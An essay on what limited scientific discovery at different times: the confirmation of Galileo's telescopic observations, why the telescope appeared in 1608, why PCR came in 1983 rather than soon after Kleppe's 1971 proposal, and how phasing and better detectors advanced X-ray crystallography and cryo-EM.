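Galileo had no easy way to prove that Jupiter's moons were not flaws in his lenses. On 24 and 25 April 1610 he tried to show them to guests of Giovanni Magini, a rival professor in Bologna. Galileo saw two moons on the first night and all four on the second, but others saw none or said they saw none. Magini called the moons an optical illusion, and his assistant Martin Horky soon published an attack on Galileo.

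Some of the guests may have been unwilling to see anything, but the telescope was also hard to use. A beginner looking into the concave eyepiece sees the inside of the tube with a small bright window at the end, and has to learn to look through the window. The view also shifts whenever the eye moves. Van Helden thinks a few minutes' practice was not enough.

Kepler supported Galileo in print before seeing anything himself. He then borrowed a telescope that Galileo had made for the Elector of Cologne. Edward Carlos, who translated *The Sidereal Messenger* into English, recounts that Kepler and several friends saw the Moon's mountains and three of Jupiter's moons, and that Kepler published their names with the results. The named witnesses mattered because others were keeping quiet. Galileo complained in a letter to Kepler of 19 August 1610, reprinted by Famous Trials, that many people in five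 Italian cities had seen the moons but would not commit themselves.

Kepler's observations ruled out wishful thinking by Galileo, but Galileo had also made the telescope Kepler used, so a determined sceptic could still blame the instrument, as with the radio bursts at Parkes. Clavius reportedly joked around September that Galileo must have put the moons into the telescope first. By mid-December Clavius had seen them himself, and in January 1611 his fellow Jesuits at the Roman College confirmed the phases of Venus with a thirty-power telescope. In England, Harriot had already seen the moons in October 1610 through a twenty-power telescope he had made himself. Harriot's observation was the more independent test, but the Jesuits' word carried far more weight in Italy.

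### The four signs

The first of the four signs is missing for Galileo's most famous discovery, the moons of Jupiter, because nobody had suspected they existed or looked for them. The sign is present for Venus, which Plato had placed beyond the Sun, Aristotle had placed nearer, and Copernicus had placed in orbit around the Sun. If Copernicus was right, Venus should appear nearly full on the far side of the Sun and as a thin crescent on the near side, but nobody could check this with the naked eye. The sign is also present for the Milky Way, because astronomers had long argued about what it was made of. The lack of an earlier search is poor evidence that an instrument was unnecessary, because an unexpected discovery can depend on an instrument as much as an expected one does.

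The second sign is clear, because the phases of Venus and the shape of Saturn were too small for the naked eye to see and Jupiter's glare hid its moons. The third is just as clear for sunspots. After Harriot, Johannes Fabricius in East Frisia, the Jesuit Christoph Scheiner in Bavaria and Galileo all observed them during 1611. Major discoveries then stopped because the concave eyepiece gave too narrow a view for higher magnifications to be practical. Van Helden counts only minor additions after the summer of 1611. Major discoveries resumed when telescopes with convex eyepieces came into use in the 1640s. Kepler had described a combination of two convex lenses in 1611, but he never built it.

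Van Helden thinks Galileo might also have found Saturn's largest moon, Titan, if he had looked carefully in 1612. A telescope with a 15 mm opening shows stars about 1.7 magnitudes fainter than an eye with a 7 mm pupil can see alone, which moves the limit from about magnitude 6 to 7.7. Titan's magnitude is slightly over 8, so Galileo would probably have needed a wider opening.

The fourth sign, that the discoveries go to those who own the instrument, fits the discovery of Jupiter's moons in 1610 well. Zik and colleagues cite evidence that hardly anyone without one of Galileo's telescopes could have seen the moons before September of that year. The sign fits the discovery of lunar mountains less well. Harriot drew the Moon through a six-power telescope on 5 August 1609 (26 July in the English calendar), months before Galileo's drawings. Some historians think that Galileo's training in drawing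 and his friendships with painters helped him recognise the changing patches of light and dark as shadows cast by mountains. If so, the discovery depended on his knowledge of art as well as on a telescope.

Simon Marius, a German astronomer, may be an exception to the fourth sign. He claimed in 1614 that he had seen three of Jupiter's moons on 8 January 1610 through a spyglass from the Low Countries. If he had, an instrument much weaker than Galileo's would have been enough. Zik and colleagues conclude that he could not have seen them. They calculate that the sky was still too bright at about five in the evening, the time Marius gave, and they assume that his spyglass magnified six times, like Harriot's.

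Neither step is secure. No description of Marius's telescope survives. They also convert five o'clock using the modern time zone, but a clock in Ansbach in 1610 probably followed the local sun and would have struck five about twenty minutes later. The sky would still have been brighter then than when their replica first showed the moons, but "about five" could cover the remaining half hour. Their argument makes the claim doubtful but does not disprove it.

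### Why nobody built a telescope sooner

Venetian glassmakers were producing spectacles with convex lenses by 1300, and concave lenses for short sight were in use by the fifteenth century. Giambattista della Porta, a scholar in Naples, wrote in 1589 about combining the two to see distant things larger and more clearly. Yet according to the publisher's page for Willach and van Helden's *Long Route to the Invention of the Telescope*, no one had a telescope in the summer of 1608, and telescopes were widespread a year later.

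Rolf Willach, an optical engineer, tested old lenses to find out why, and reports the results in *The origins of the telescope*. Medieval spectacle-makers cut their lenses from blown glass balls. No blown ball is perfectly round, so the lenses were adequate for reading but too distorted to serve as telescope objectives. In the late fifteenth century, makers in Nuremberg began grinding the curved side against a hollow metal mould, which produced much better lenses when done carefully.

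Most lenses of the period made poor telescope objectives. Willach tested 57 lenses from the early sixteenth to the mid-seventeenth century by using each as the objective of a simple telescope, with a modern eyepiece, and photographing an eye chart six metres away. Five lenses were fairly good, four were mediocre and 48 were extremely bad. Even the good ones magnified the chart without revealing more than the naked eye could see, because their outer parts curved too strongly. But when Willach covered the rim with a cardboard ring that left a 10 mm opening, the smallest letters became legible.

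He concludes that Lipperhey's contribution was this ring. A better way of grinding would have been hard to copy, whereas anyone who looked at the front of a spyglass could see a ring and make another. This would explain how so many spectacle-makers succeeded within months after everyone had failed for decades. The argument is indirect, since it starts from how fast the invention spread. But a sketch of a spyglass that della Porta made in August 1609 gives it some support, because Van Helden reads a small circle at the front as an opening about 1 cm wide.

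If Willach is right, the obstacle changed over time. Before about 1500, no spectacle-maker could produce a good enough objective. For most of the following century a few could, but they lacked the idea of covering most of the lens. Optical theory made that idea less likely, because it led scholars such as William Bourne in England to want the largest lenses and mirrors they could get. The Italians' mirrors also needed surfaces several times as accurate as those of a lens.

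Having the idea would not always have been enough, either. The ring made no significant difference to 52 of Willach's 57 lenses, the mediocre and bad ones. Someone who thought of it in 1550 and tried it on a single lens would have failed about nine times in ten, and might reasonably have given up. A spectacle-maker with many lenses to try would have had a much better chance.

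## Listing the missing ingredients: why PCR came in 1983 and not earlier

Like the ring that Willach thinks made the telescope possible, PCR looks simple in hindsight, but an early trial could easily fail under the wrong conditions. One laboratory described the main steps in 1971, tried them, got poor results and moved on. In 1983 Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Cetus Corporation in California, thought of the method independently. To find out what was missing in those twelve years, we can list everything PCR needs and ask when an ordinary laboratory, rather than the best-equipped one, could have obtained each item.

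### How the reaction works

A DNA molecule has two strands, each a chain of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, A, T, G and C. An A on one strand always pairs with a T on the other, and a G with a C, so either strand can be reconstructed from the other. An enzyme called DNA polymerase does this, but it can't start on a bare strand. It needs a primer, a short piece of DNA already attached to the strand, and it lengthens the primer in one direction only.

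Mullis (1990), in *The Unusual Origin of the Polymerase Chain Reaction*, gives the recipe he recommended by then:

1. Heat the DNA to about 98°C, which separates the strands.
2. Cool it to about 60°C so that two primers can attach, one to each strand. Each primer is 20 to 30 bases long and matches one end of the target, and the two point towards each other.
3. Let the polymerase extend both primers across the target.
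4. Repeat.

Each new strand includes a site where the opposite primer can attach, so the copies from one cycle serve as templates in the next. If the polymerase copies a fraction E of the templates in each cycle, then after n cycles

copies = starting molecules × (1 + E)ⁿ.

Thirty perfect cycles (E = 1) turn one molecule into 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At 80% efficiency, they produce 1.8³⁰, or about 46 million, less than a twentieth as many. With only one primer, the polymerase could copy the original strand but not the copies, so thirty perfect cycles would add only thirty copies.

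The two primers also set the length of the product. A strand copied from the original DNA starts at one primer and runs past the far end of the target. A copy of that strand starts at the other primer and stops where the first strand began. Starting from one molecule, thirty perfect cycles would produce only 60 strands that are too long and about two billion of exactly the right length.

### When each ingredient became available

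The best evidence on when PCR became practical comes from a lawsuit. The chemical company Du Pont sued Cetus in 1989 to overturn its PCR patents, arguing that Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory had described the method in the 1970s. Hamilton Smith, a Nobel laureate who had advised Cetus since 1980, told the U.S. District Court (1991) in San Francisco that PCR would have been practical from about 1976 or 1977. That early date helped Cetus, because the longer everyone else had missed the method, the less obvious it looked. But Arthur Kornberg, who discovered DNA polymerase and testified for Du Pont, had already accepted that PCR would have been practical in 1982. It probably became practical sometime between those dates.

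| Ingredient | First available | Available to an ordinary laboratory | Needed for the first PCR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA polymerase | 1955 | On sale by 1982 at the latest | Yes |
| Synthetic primers | 1960s, handmade in a few laboratories | About 1982 | Yes |
| The target's sequence at both ends | Very few by 1971 | After 1977, when Frederick Sanger published a fast sequencing method | Yes |
| A way to sort DNA by length (gel electrophoresis) | About 1970 | Mid-1970s | Yes |
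| Heat-stable polymerase (Taq) | 1976 | 1987 | No |
| Machine to cycle the temperature | About 1985, at Cetus | November 1987 | No |

The first successful PCR used polymerase from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, so PCR did not have to wait for Taq, an enzyme from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. The heating step destroyed the *E. coli* enzyme, so Mullis and his technician added more in every cycle. They could also change the temperature by hand.

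### What Khorana's laboratory tried

Khorana's group was building an entire gene by chemical synthesis, which was slow and would yield perhaps a few micrograms. In 1971 Kjell Kleppe, a Norwegian who had worked in the laboratory, and his colleagues ended a paper by proposing a way to make more of it. They would separate the DNA strands, let a primer attach to each and add polymerase, which should turn one molecule into two. "The whole cycle could be repeated," they wrote, with fresh enzyme each time. Kleppe had presented some of his work at a conference in 1969, according to Science Norway's *A Norwegian's discovery paved the way for the coronavirus tests*.

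The group had polymerase, could make its own primers, and knew the gene's sequence because it was building the gene, yet the reaction didn't work well. At the trial, lawyers took Smith through the documents that followed. In 1972 Khorana told a funding agency that preliminary results were encouraging. In 1974 he and a colleague, Panet, reported a "severe limitation" on how much DNA the reaction could make, even with at least ten primers for every template. They switched to anchoring one strand to cellulose particles to keep the two strands in separate tubes. In 1975 Khorana reported that the original reaction had gone through only "two to three rounds" and had not copied the whole gene. Three perfect rounds would have multiplied the DNA only eightfold.

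Smith gave two reasons for the failure. One was the choice of gene, whose separated strands tend to fold into a cloverleaf. Polymerase either stops at a fold or skips across it. If it stops, the copy has no site for the opposite primer and can't be copied in the next cycle. A copy made by skipping a fold can keep multiplying, but it is missing part of the gene.

The other reason was that the group probably started with too much DNA. It wanted to manufacture the gene, so it would naturally have begun with about a microgram and hoped to get two. At that concentration, the separated strands tend to rejoin before the polymerase can copy them. PCR usually starts with between a hundredth and a millionth as much. But from a hundredth of a microgram, the group would have needed seven perfect cycles just to get back to one microgram, which can't have looked attractive.

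Smith was explaining the failure in hindsight and on behalf of Cetus. But the move to separate tubes supports his second point, because it would have made most sense if the group thought that rejoining strands were the problem.

### Four explanations for the delay

Hardly anyone else tried because primers were scarce. Making them by hand was laborious, and Smith testified that they were becoming readily available only by 1982. But Khorana's group had primers and still failed. It could even have had more primers per template by using less of the gene. A supply that gave ten primers per template with a microgram of DNA would have given a thousand with a hundredth of a microgram.

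The lack of known DNA sequences was just as serious an obstacle until about 1977. Designing a primer requires knowing the bases at that end of the target, and in 1971 hardly anyone knew them for a natural gene. Mullis recalls the geneticist Joshua Lederberg saying in 1984 that he and Kornberg had wondered, about twenty years earlier, whether polymerase could make DNA in bulk. Mullis replied that primers were hard to get in those days and there were hardly any sequences. He was right, but his reply is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same article that all the elements of PCR had been available for more than 15 years before he thought of it.

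Another possibility is that biologists already had what they needed. From the 1970s they could clone DNA by inserting it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. National Geographic describes cloning as still the state of the art in the 1980s. Cloning must have reduced the demand for something like PCR, and it may be why Khorana's group didn't return to the problem. But it was slow. Magnar Bjørås, a Norwegian professor, told Science Norway that his laboratory's first PCR machine did in two hours what used to take two months. Cloning suited people who wanted a large supply of one gene, but not those who wanted to check the same gene in many patients, as Cetus did. The Simons Foundation's *Exponentially Important* describes the company's work on a prenatal test for sickle cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease.

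Lars Haarr, who later worked in the same department as Kleppe, is only half right in thinking that Kleppe and his colleagues didn't see what their discovery was good for. The group did have a use in mind, since Khorana expressed the hope in his 1972 application that polymerase would ensure the "permanent availability" of a synthetic gene. But the group seems to have missed that the same reaction could pick out one rare sequence from a mass of other DNA, which later made PCR so valuable.

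It is also unclear whether the group had thought about how quickly the copies would multiply. When the US patent office re-examined the patents in 1990, it found no mention of exponential copying in the papers from Khorana's laboratory (Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan, 2006, *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development*). Kleppe may have thought it too obvious to mention, since repeating a cycle that turns one molecule into two implies doubling. But expecting thirty doublings would have given the group a good reason to start with very little DNA, which it apparently didn't do.

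### From Mullis's idea to a working method

Mullis thought of PCR while working on a different problem, how to read a single base in human DNA. Driving to his cabin one night in the spring of 1983, he decided to use two primers, one on each strand, so that each result would check the other. He worried that stray building blocks in the sample would spoil the experiment, so he thought of using them up in a preliminary round of copying. He realised that this round would double the amount of target DNA, and that he could repeat it as often as he liked.

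A surplus of primers helped lead Mullis to PCR. In his Nobel lecture, *The Polymerase Chain Reaction*, Mullis (1993) recalls that a machine in his laboratory was making primers faster than anyone at Cetus could use them, and that he liked the second primer partly because it would use up some of the surplus. He searched the literature for earlier attempts and found none, but Kleppe's proposal came at the end of a paper, where a search of abstracts could easily have missed it.

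In the lecture, Mullis says there was "not a single unknown in the scheme". Each step was familiar, but he needed the rest of the year to make them work together. In September he heated human DNA once, added primers and polymerase, and left the tube at 37°C overnight, hoping the new strands would separate on their own. He saw no product. After more failures he switched to an easier target, and on 16 December 1983 he and his technician, Fred Faloona, copied part of a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA.

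The fragment was 25 base pairs long, and the primers were 11 and 13 bases long. Primers this short would not have worked in human DNA. A given sequence of 11 bases occurs by chance about once in 4¹¹, or 4.2 million, positions. An accidental match is therefore very unlikely in a plasmid of about 5,000 base pairs, but the 3 billion base pairs of the human genome would contain more than a thousand matches, counting both strands.

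According to Fore and colleagues, some senior researchers at Cetus still doubted in the summer of 1984 that PCR worked as Mullis claimed. They had some reason to doubt it, because he had begun with faint bands from a fragment that consisted almost entirely of the primers he had added, and his results with human DNA were not yet convincing.

That summer Cetus assigned more people to the problem, among them Henry Erlich, Norman Arnheim, Randall Saiki and Steven Scharf. They tried to copy 110 base pairs of the human gene for beta-globin, the site of the sickle cell mutation. *Single-Cell Isolation and Gene Analysis* describes the procedure as 20 to 27 cycles of two minutes at 95°C and two minutes at 37°C, with new enzyme in every cycle. Smith estimated that a thorough search for the right conditions (the amounts of primer, template, enzyme and magnesium, and the timings) could involve a million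 combinations, so the team had to rely on judgement and luck.

Erlich told Spahich, in *A Not-So-Simple Idea*, that the product was at first just a smear on the gel. Late in 1984 he and Saiki applied a radioactive probe that sticks only to beta-globin, which revealed a distinct band at 110 base pairs. Only about 1% of the DNA they had made was the target, but the target had been about one part in 27 million of the human DNA they started with, so its share had risen roughly 270,000-fold. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Fore and colleagues say that an experiment by Scharf and Faloona on 14 November gave the first reliable results, while the Simons Foundation credits Saiki's months of trial and error.

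Most of the product was wrong because the *E. coli* enzyme worked best at 37°C, a temperature at which primers also stick to imperfectly matching sites. In 1985 David Gelfand and Susanne Stoffel, also at Cetus, purified Taq, which survives the heating step and copies DNA at about 70°C. The team could now put everything into a tube, close it and change only the temperature. Primers attached mostly to the right sites, and beta-globin appeared as a clear band without any probe. The old enzyme had given a visible band for another human gene that spring, so Taq was not essential even for a clean result. Taq might have helped Khorana's group more than it helped Mullis, because many of the folds that blocked the polymerase would have opened at 70°C.

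Cetus engineers had built a crude machine, called Mr. Cycle, so that nobody had to move tubes between water baths by hand. Taq made a simpler machine possible, one that only had to heat and cool, because the enzyme no longer needed a fresh dose in every cycle. Cetus and its partner Perkin-Elmer began selling a machine for Taq in November 1987, and the team published its results with the enzyme in 1988.

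Mullis received half of the *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1993* for inventing PCR, and the rest of the team received none of it. He deserves credit for the idea and, with Faloona, for demonstrating it on a plasmid. The others turned a doubtful result into a method that worked on human DNA and that other laboratories could use.

### The binding constraint in 1971 and in 1983

In 1971 most laboratories lacked both primers and sequences, and having one without the other would not have helped. Khorana's group had both, and seems to have lacked only the right conditions. Someone could test this by repeating the group's experiment with the enzymes of 1971, a gene that doesn't fold up and a hundredth as much DNA. If it worked, PCR could have existed more than ten years earlier than it did, though few people could have used it. Smith thought that in 1969 or 1970 PCR would have been interesting in theory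 but not widely practical.

By 1983 the missing ingredient was the idea of PCR itself. Erlich's laboratory, next door to Mullis's, had a supply of primers and badly needed a way to detect a rare gene, yet nobody there had thought of PCR. Mullis says he explained it to perhaps a hundred people before one, the company's patent lawyer, agreed it was important. Smith had not heard of anyone outside Cetus doing PCR before the team published in December 1985.

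Khorana's group gave up in 1975, and Bernstein reports that Cetus's lawyer called the gap between then and 1985 "among the most compelling evidence in the case". It was weaker evidence than he suggested, because few laboratories could have done PCR early in that gap. The jury upheld the patents, but it was deciding whether Du Pont had proved them invalid, not why PCR came late.

Mullis had his idea about a year after PCR became practical if Kornberg's date is right, or six or seven years after if Smith's is. So a shortage of ingredients explains at least five of the twelve years between Kleppe's paper and Mullis's drive, and perhaps eleven. It is fairly certain that the idea was what was missing by 1983, since experts on both sides agreed that PCR would have been practical by then. The explanation for Khorana's failure is much less certain, because it relies largely on Smith.

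## Finding the weakest part: X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy

At the end of 1984 the weakest ingredient of PCR was the *E. coli* polymerase, and replacing it with Taq improved the whole method.

Many instruments have one part that limits the performance of the whole, however good the other parts are. Limits of this kind held back X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), the two main ways of finding the shapes of large biological molecules, for decades. Crystallographers had no way to recover information that their detectors could not record, while cryo-EM mainly lacked a good enough camera.

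Both methods deal in angstroms (Å). An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the diameter of a hydrogen atom.

### Diffraction and the spacing of atoms in salt

Visible light has a wavelength of about 5,000 Å, far too long to distinguish individual atoms. X-rays have wavelengths of about 1 Å, but nobody had a lens that could focus them into a picture of a molecule. In 1912 Max von Laue suggested that the regular rows of atoms in a crystal would scatter X-rays into a pattern. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping tested the idea in Munich with a crystal of copper sulphate, and spots appeared on their photographic plate.

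Lawrence Bragg, a 22-year-old student at Cambridge, explained the spots later that year. He treated a crystal as a stack of parallel layers of atoms, a distance d apart, each reflecting a little of the beam. If the beam strikes the layers at an angle θ, a wave reflected from one layer travels 2d sin θ further than a wave reflected from the layer above. The two reinforce each other only if that extra distance is a whole number n of wavelengths λ:

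nλ = 2d sin θ.

X-rays from a copper tube have a wavelength of 1.54 Å, and the layers parallel to the faces of a salt crystal reflect them strongly at 15.85°, an angle whose sine is 0.273. The spacing between the layers is therefore d = 1.54 / (2 × 0.273) = 2.82 Å.

In 1913 nobody knew the wavelength of any X-ray, so Bragg and his father William, who had built a spectrometer to measure the angles, calculated d from the density of salt. A cubic centimetre of salt weighs 2.16 grams and contains about 4.46 × 10²² sodium and chloride ions. If the ions alternate on a cubic grid, each occupies a cube 2.82 × 10⁻⁸ cm wide, which is again 2.82 Å. With d known, the Braggs could work out the wavelength and use it on other crystals.

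### The phase problem

Bragg's law gives the distances between layers. To find out where the atoms are, crystallographers have to add up a set of waves, one for each spot. In one dimension, the density of electrons at position x is

ρ(x) = Σ Aₕ cos(2πhx − φₕ),

where h is the number of crests in one repeating unit of the crystal, A the wave's height (its amplitude) and φ its phase, which fixes where the crests fall. The brightness of a spot gives A, but a detector can't record φ. Perutz (1962) told his Nobel audience that half the information needed for the image was therefore missing.

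Shifting a single wave can change where the atoms appear to be. For example, one wave might have one crest per unit, and another of equal height might have two. If both have a crest at the start of the unit, their sum has one tall peak there, which looks like a single atom. If the second wave shifts by half its wavelength, the sum has two lower peaks, about a fifth of the way in from either end. The spots are equally bright in both cases.

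Crystallographers could find the structure of a simple substance by guessing an arrangement of atoms, calculating the pattern it would produce and comparing that with the photograph. The Nobel Prize's *Speed read* notes that this worked for compounds with tens of atoms but was hopeless for proteins, which have thousands.

| Structure | Year | Atoms to place, leaving out hydrogen | How people got past the missing phases |
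|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1913 | Two kinds, on a regular grid | Guessed the arrangement and checked it |
| Penicillin | 1945 | 23 | Compared salts with different metals, plus trial and error |
| DNA | 1953 | A short unit, repeated along a helix | Built a model and compared it with X-ray images |
| Myoglobin | 1958 | About 1,200 | Added heavy atoms |
| Haemoglobin | 1959 | About 5,000 | Added heavy atoms |

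X-ray diffraction made all five discoveries possible, but the first three did not need a general solution to the phase problem. Watson and Crick, for example, never measured the phases for DNA.

### Perutz's heavy atoms

In 1934 J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) photographed X-ray diffraction patterns from crystals of the protein pepsin and found spots from spacings almost as small as the distances between atoms. The crystals, X-ray tubes and film of the 1930s could therefore already record fine detail. Max Perutz started a doctorate under Bernal in 1936, according to the American Crystallographic Association's *Obituary*, and soon began working on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. For the next 17 years he had diffraction patterns but not the phases he needed to work out the structure from them. He proposed a model made of parallel rods, which turned out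 to be wrong.

The solution came from a method that J. M. Robertson had used on small molecules in Glasgow in the 1930s. The experimenter attaches a heavy atom, such as mercury, to every molecule in the crystal without disturbing the rest, and photographs the crystal with and without it. According to The Scientist's *The Father of Us All*, nearly every physicist thought one or two heavy atoms would make no visible difference to a molecule as large as haemoglobin.

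A rough calculation shows why Perutz was right to try. Two mercury atoms have 160 electrons, less than 0.5% of the total in haemoglobin. But the waves from a protein's atoms mostly cancel, so their combined strength grows only as the square root of their number. About 5,000 atoms with seven electrons each give a combined strength of 7 × √5,000, or roughly 495. Two mercury atoms give 80 × √2, or 113. The mercury wave is nearly a quarter as strong as the wave from everything else, enough to visibly change the brightness of many spots.

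In 1953 Perutz attached the mercury and saw the changes. They show where the mercury atoms are, and so give the amplitude H and phase of the mercury's own wave. If P is the amplitude of a spot without mercury and Q its amplitude with mercury, then

Q² = P² + H² + 2PH cos(φ − φ_H),

where φ is the missing phase and φ_H the phase of the mercury wave. Two different values of φ usually satisfy this equation, so a crystallographer needs at least a second heavy-atom crystal to choose between them.

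In practice, two kinds of heavy-atom crystal were sometimes too few. In 1966 Richard Henderson, who later turned to electron microscopy, joined a Cambridge group working on the protein chymotrypsin. Henderson (2017), in *From electron crystallography to single particle cryoEM*, recalls that only 10 of the protein's 241 amino acids were recognisable in their first map, which was made with two kinds. After six months' work on a third, they could interpret the whole map. The protein was the same, so most of the improvement must have come from better phases.

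John Kendrew, one of Perutz's first students, chose myoglobin, a protein from muscle that is a quarter the size of haemoglobin. It lacks the sulphur-containing sites to which mercury attaches in haemoglobin, as Chemistry World explains, so his group had to find other places for heavy atoms. They still finished first, with a map at 6 Å in 1958 and one at 2 Å in 1960. (A smaller number means finer detail.)

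### What computing added

Heavy atoms supplied the phases, but crystallographers still had to add up the waves. Calculating a map at 10,000 points from 1,000 spots requires adding ten million terms. The number of spots grows as the inverse cube of the resolution, so going from 6 Å to 2 Å requires 27 times as many spots.

As a student, Michael Rossmann solved the structures of three small molecules with a slide rule and hand calculators. After joining Perutz, he programmed EDSAC 2, a computer built in Cambridge, to calculate haemoglobin's phases, as he describes in a memoir published by the International Union of Crystallography. In the summer of 1959, Perutz's group obtained a map at 5.5 Å resolution and was amazed to see that haemoglobin's chains folded like myoglobin.

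The lack of phases held the method back first, and calculation became the next obstacle soon after Perutz solved the phase problem. A computer would not have helped him in 1950, because he had no phases to put into it. Heavy atoms might not have been enough in 1940 without a computer, since doing the three-dimensional sums by hand would have been extremely laborious. Perutz and Kendrew shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1962.

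### Photographing molecules that electrons destroy

Crystallography needs crystals, and many proteins, especially those embedded in cell membranes, rarely form good ones. An electron microscope can work without crystals, and it avoids the phase problem because its magnetic lenses focus the electrons into an image. Wavelength doesn't limit its resolution, since electrons accelerated through 200,000 volts have a wavelength of about 0.02 Å, according to *Structural Biology*, a history of the field.

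Electrons destroy the sample as they image it. For every electron that scatters usefully, three or four deposit energy in the sample, breaking chemical bonds. When a bond breaks, its two atoms move from about 1.5 Å apart to about 3.5 Å apart. Henderson (1995), in *The potential and limitations of neutrons, electrons and X-rays*, calculated that X-rays do several hundred times more damage than electrons for the same amount of useful scattering. X-ray crystallography still works because a crystal spreads the damage over an enormous number of identical molecules.

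The microscopist therefore has to use very few electrons, which makes the picture extremely noisy. *Ribosome structures to near-atomic resolution from thirty thousand cryo-EM particles* (Bai, Fernandez and colleagues, 2013) used 16 electrons per square angstrom. Electrons arrive at random, so a patch that should receive 16 typically receives between 12 and 20, an error of 25%. Averaging 10,000 pictures of the same view would cut the error to 0.25%.

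Cooling the sample slows the damage, and freezing also stops the water from evaporating in the microscope's vacuum. But water normally freezes into crystals, which disturb the molecules and scatter electrons strongly. In 1978 Kendrew, by then head of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg, persuaded Jacques Dubochet to work on the problem. By the early 1980s Dubochet's group had a method. They put a drop of solution on a small metal grid, blotted it with filter paper until only a thin film remained, and plunged the grid into liquid ethane cooled by liquid nitrogen. The water solidified before crystals could form. Henderson notes that most people still used essentially the same method 35 years later.

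Joachim Frank had been working on the averaging since 1975. The molecules lie in the ice at random angles, so the program has to work out how each one is turned before it can average anything:

1. Find the molecules in each picture and cut them out.
2. Sort them into groups that show the same view, and average each group.
3. Combine the views into a rough three-dimensional model.
4. Compare every single picture with the model from all angles, correct its estimated orientation, build a better model and repeat.

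An error in the last step can reinforce itself, because noise aligned to a wrong model tends to resemble that model. Henderson's group got an early structure of the enzyme β-galactosidase this way and did not believe it, though it later turned out to be roughly right.

### Henderson's calculation and the gap

By the 1990s every step worked, so researchers could ask how good the results should be. Henderson calculated in 1995 that if radiation damage were the only limit, about 10,000 images should be enough for an atomic structure of any molecule heavier than roughly 100,000 daltons. (A dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom, and haemoglobin weighs about 64,000 daltons.) He added that the best images of the day fell short of this ideal.

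They fell far short. In 2000 Frank's group averaged 73,000 images of a ribosome, the large molecular machine that makes proteins in a cell, and reached a resolution of 11.5 Å. By early 2013 the best published ribosome map had reached 5.5 Å, using almost 1.4 million images. According to Subramaniam, Kühlbrandt and Henderson (2026) in *Cryo-EM*, coiled stretches of protein (helices) become visible at about 7 Å, most of the side chains that distinguish one amino acid from another at about 3 Å, and water molecules at about 2 Å. Most maps before 2013 showed only blobs, and people called the field "blobology".

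Peter Rosenthal and Henderson showed in 2003 why collecting more images would not close the gap. They described the blurring with one number, the B-factor, which is larger when fine detail fades faster. The number of images needed for a resolution d grows as

N ∝ exp(B / 2d²).

| B-factor | Where it came from | How many times more images it takes to go from 8 Å to 4 Å |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Å² | An enzyme complex, 2003 | 15 billion |
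| 500 Å² | Hepatitis B virus cores, 1997 | 120,000 |
| 100 Å² | The best data by 2017 | 10 |

No laboratory could collect billions of times more data, but sharper images would make that unnecessary. Rosenthal and Henderson therefore argued for better images, and their analysis became part of the case for building better detectors.

### Why film and early cameras were not enough

Two faults degraded the images, apart from the damage itself. The first was that detectors wasted electrons. Engineers measure this with the detective quantum efficiency, or DQE:

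DQE = (signal-to-noise ratio out)² / (signal-to-noise ratio in)².

A detector with a detective quantum efficiency (DQE) of 0.3 produces an image no better than a perfect detector would produce from 30% of the electrons. A longer exposure can make up for a poor detector in ordinary photography, but not in cryo-electron microscopy, because the extra electrons would destroy the molecule.

Film had a reasonable DQE, but microscopists had to dry it for weeks before use, then develop and scan it. The digital cameras that many laboratories bought instead were much more convenient but had a worse DQE, because they converted each electron into a flash of light that spread over neighbouring pixels.

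The second fault was that the electron beam made the ice and the molecules move, probably by releasing stresses left by freezing and by creating gas. Kühlbrandt (2014), in *Cryo-EM enters a new era*, explains that a molecule must not move more than about 1 Å during an exposure. Bai and colleagues later measured an average movement of about 4 Å, and up to 10 Å in some areas. Film and the early cameras needed a second or more to take a picture, so the movement blurred it.

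A new detector dealt with both faults. In 2002 Renato Turchetta, of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory near Oxford, brought Henderson's laboratory a silicon sensor that could detect electrons directly, without converting them into light. The signal was excellent, but the beam quickly ruined the pixels. The two laboratories made the chip tougher and also thinner, so that fewer electrons bounced back into it from below. By 2009 tests showed that such a detector could beat film, and by early 2013 three companies were selling one.

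These detectors were also fast enough to record a movie of many frames instead of a single picture. Software could then trace how the molecules had moved between frames, align the frames and add them up.

### Resolution before and after

Bai and colleagues tested how much each improvement contributed. They recorded 16 frames in one second for each picture of a bacterial ribosome. When they added the frames together without correcting for movement, about 15,000 pairs of images gave a resolution of 6.5 Å, which already included the gain from the more efficient detector. Aligning short groups of frames improved this to 5.4 Å, and a statistical version of the same idea improved it to 5.1 Å. With yeast ribosomes, they reached 4.5 Å from about 36,000 images, while the 5.5 Å record had needed nearly forty times as many.

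The structure of TRPV1 convinced many biologists of cryo-EM's value. TRPV1 is a channel in the membranes of nerve cells that responds to heat and to capsaicin, which makes chilli peppers hot. Nobody had crystallised the whole channel or any of its relatives. An early cryo-EM map had a resolution of 19 Å, according to *TRPV1 Channel*, a review. In *Structure of the TRPV1 ion channel determined by electron cryo-microscopy*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2013) obtained 8.8 Å with a camera that converted electrons into light, and 3.4 Å with a direct detector and motion correction. At 3.4 Å, they could build most of an atomic model from the map.

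The detector may not explain the whole improvement, because Liao and colleagues also switched from a 200,000-volt microscope to a 300,000-volt one and used 3.4 times as many images in the final map. The extra images can't account for much. With the B-factor of 1,500 Å² that the team used to sharpen the first map, Rosenthal and Henderson's formula predicts that the extra images would improve the resolution from 8.8 Å to about 8.3 Å. The better microscope may account for more.

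| Molecule | Before direct detectors | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosome | 5.5 Å | 4.5 Å (2013) |
| TRPV1 | 8.8 Å | 3.4 Å (2013) |
| β-galactosidase | 11 Å | 6 Å, then 3.8 Å with better software, then 2.2 Å (2015) |
| An ATPase, an enzyme that handles the cell's fuel | 30 Å | 3.7 Å (2017) |

Henderson's lecture includes a more telling comparison. In 2001 Rosenthal froze a grid carrying the enzyme complex whose B-factor was 1,000 Å². The grid stayed in liquid nitrogen until 2015, when a colleague photographed it with a direct detector. The individual molecules were so clear that their orientations were obvious, which showed that sample preparation had already been good enough in 2001.

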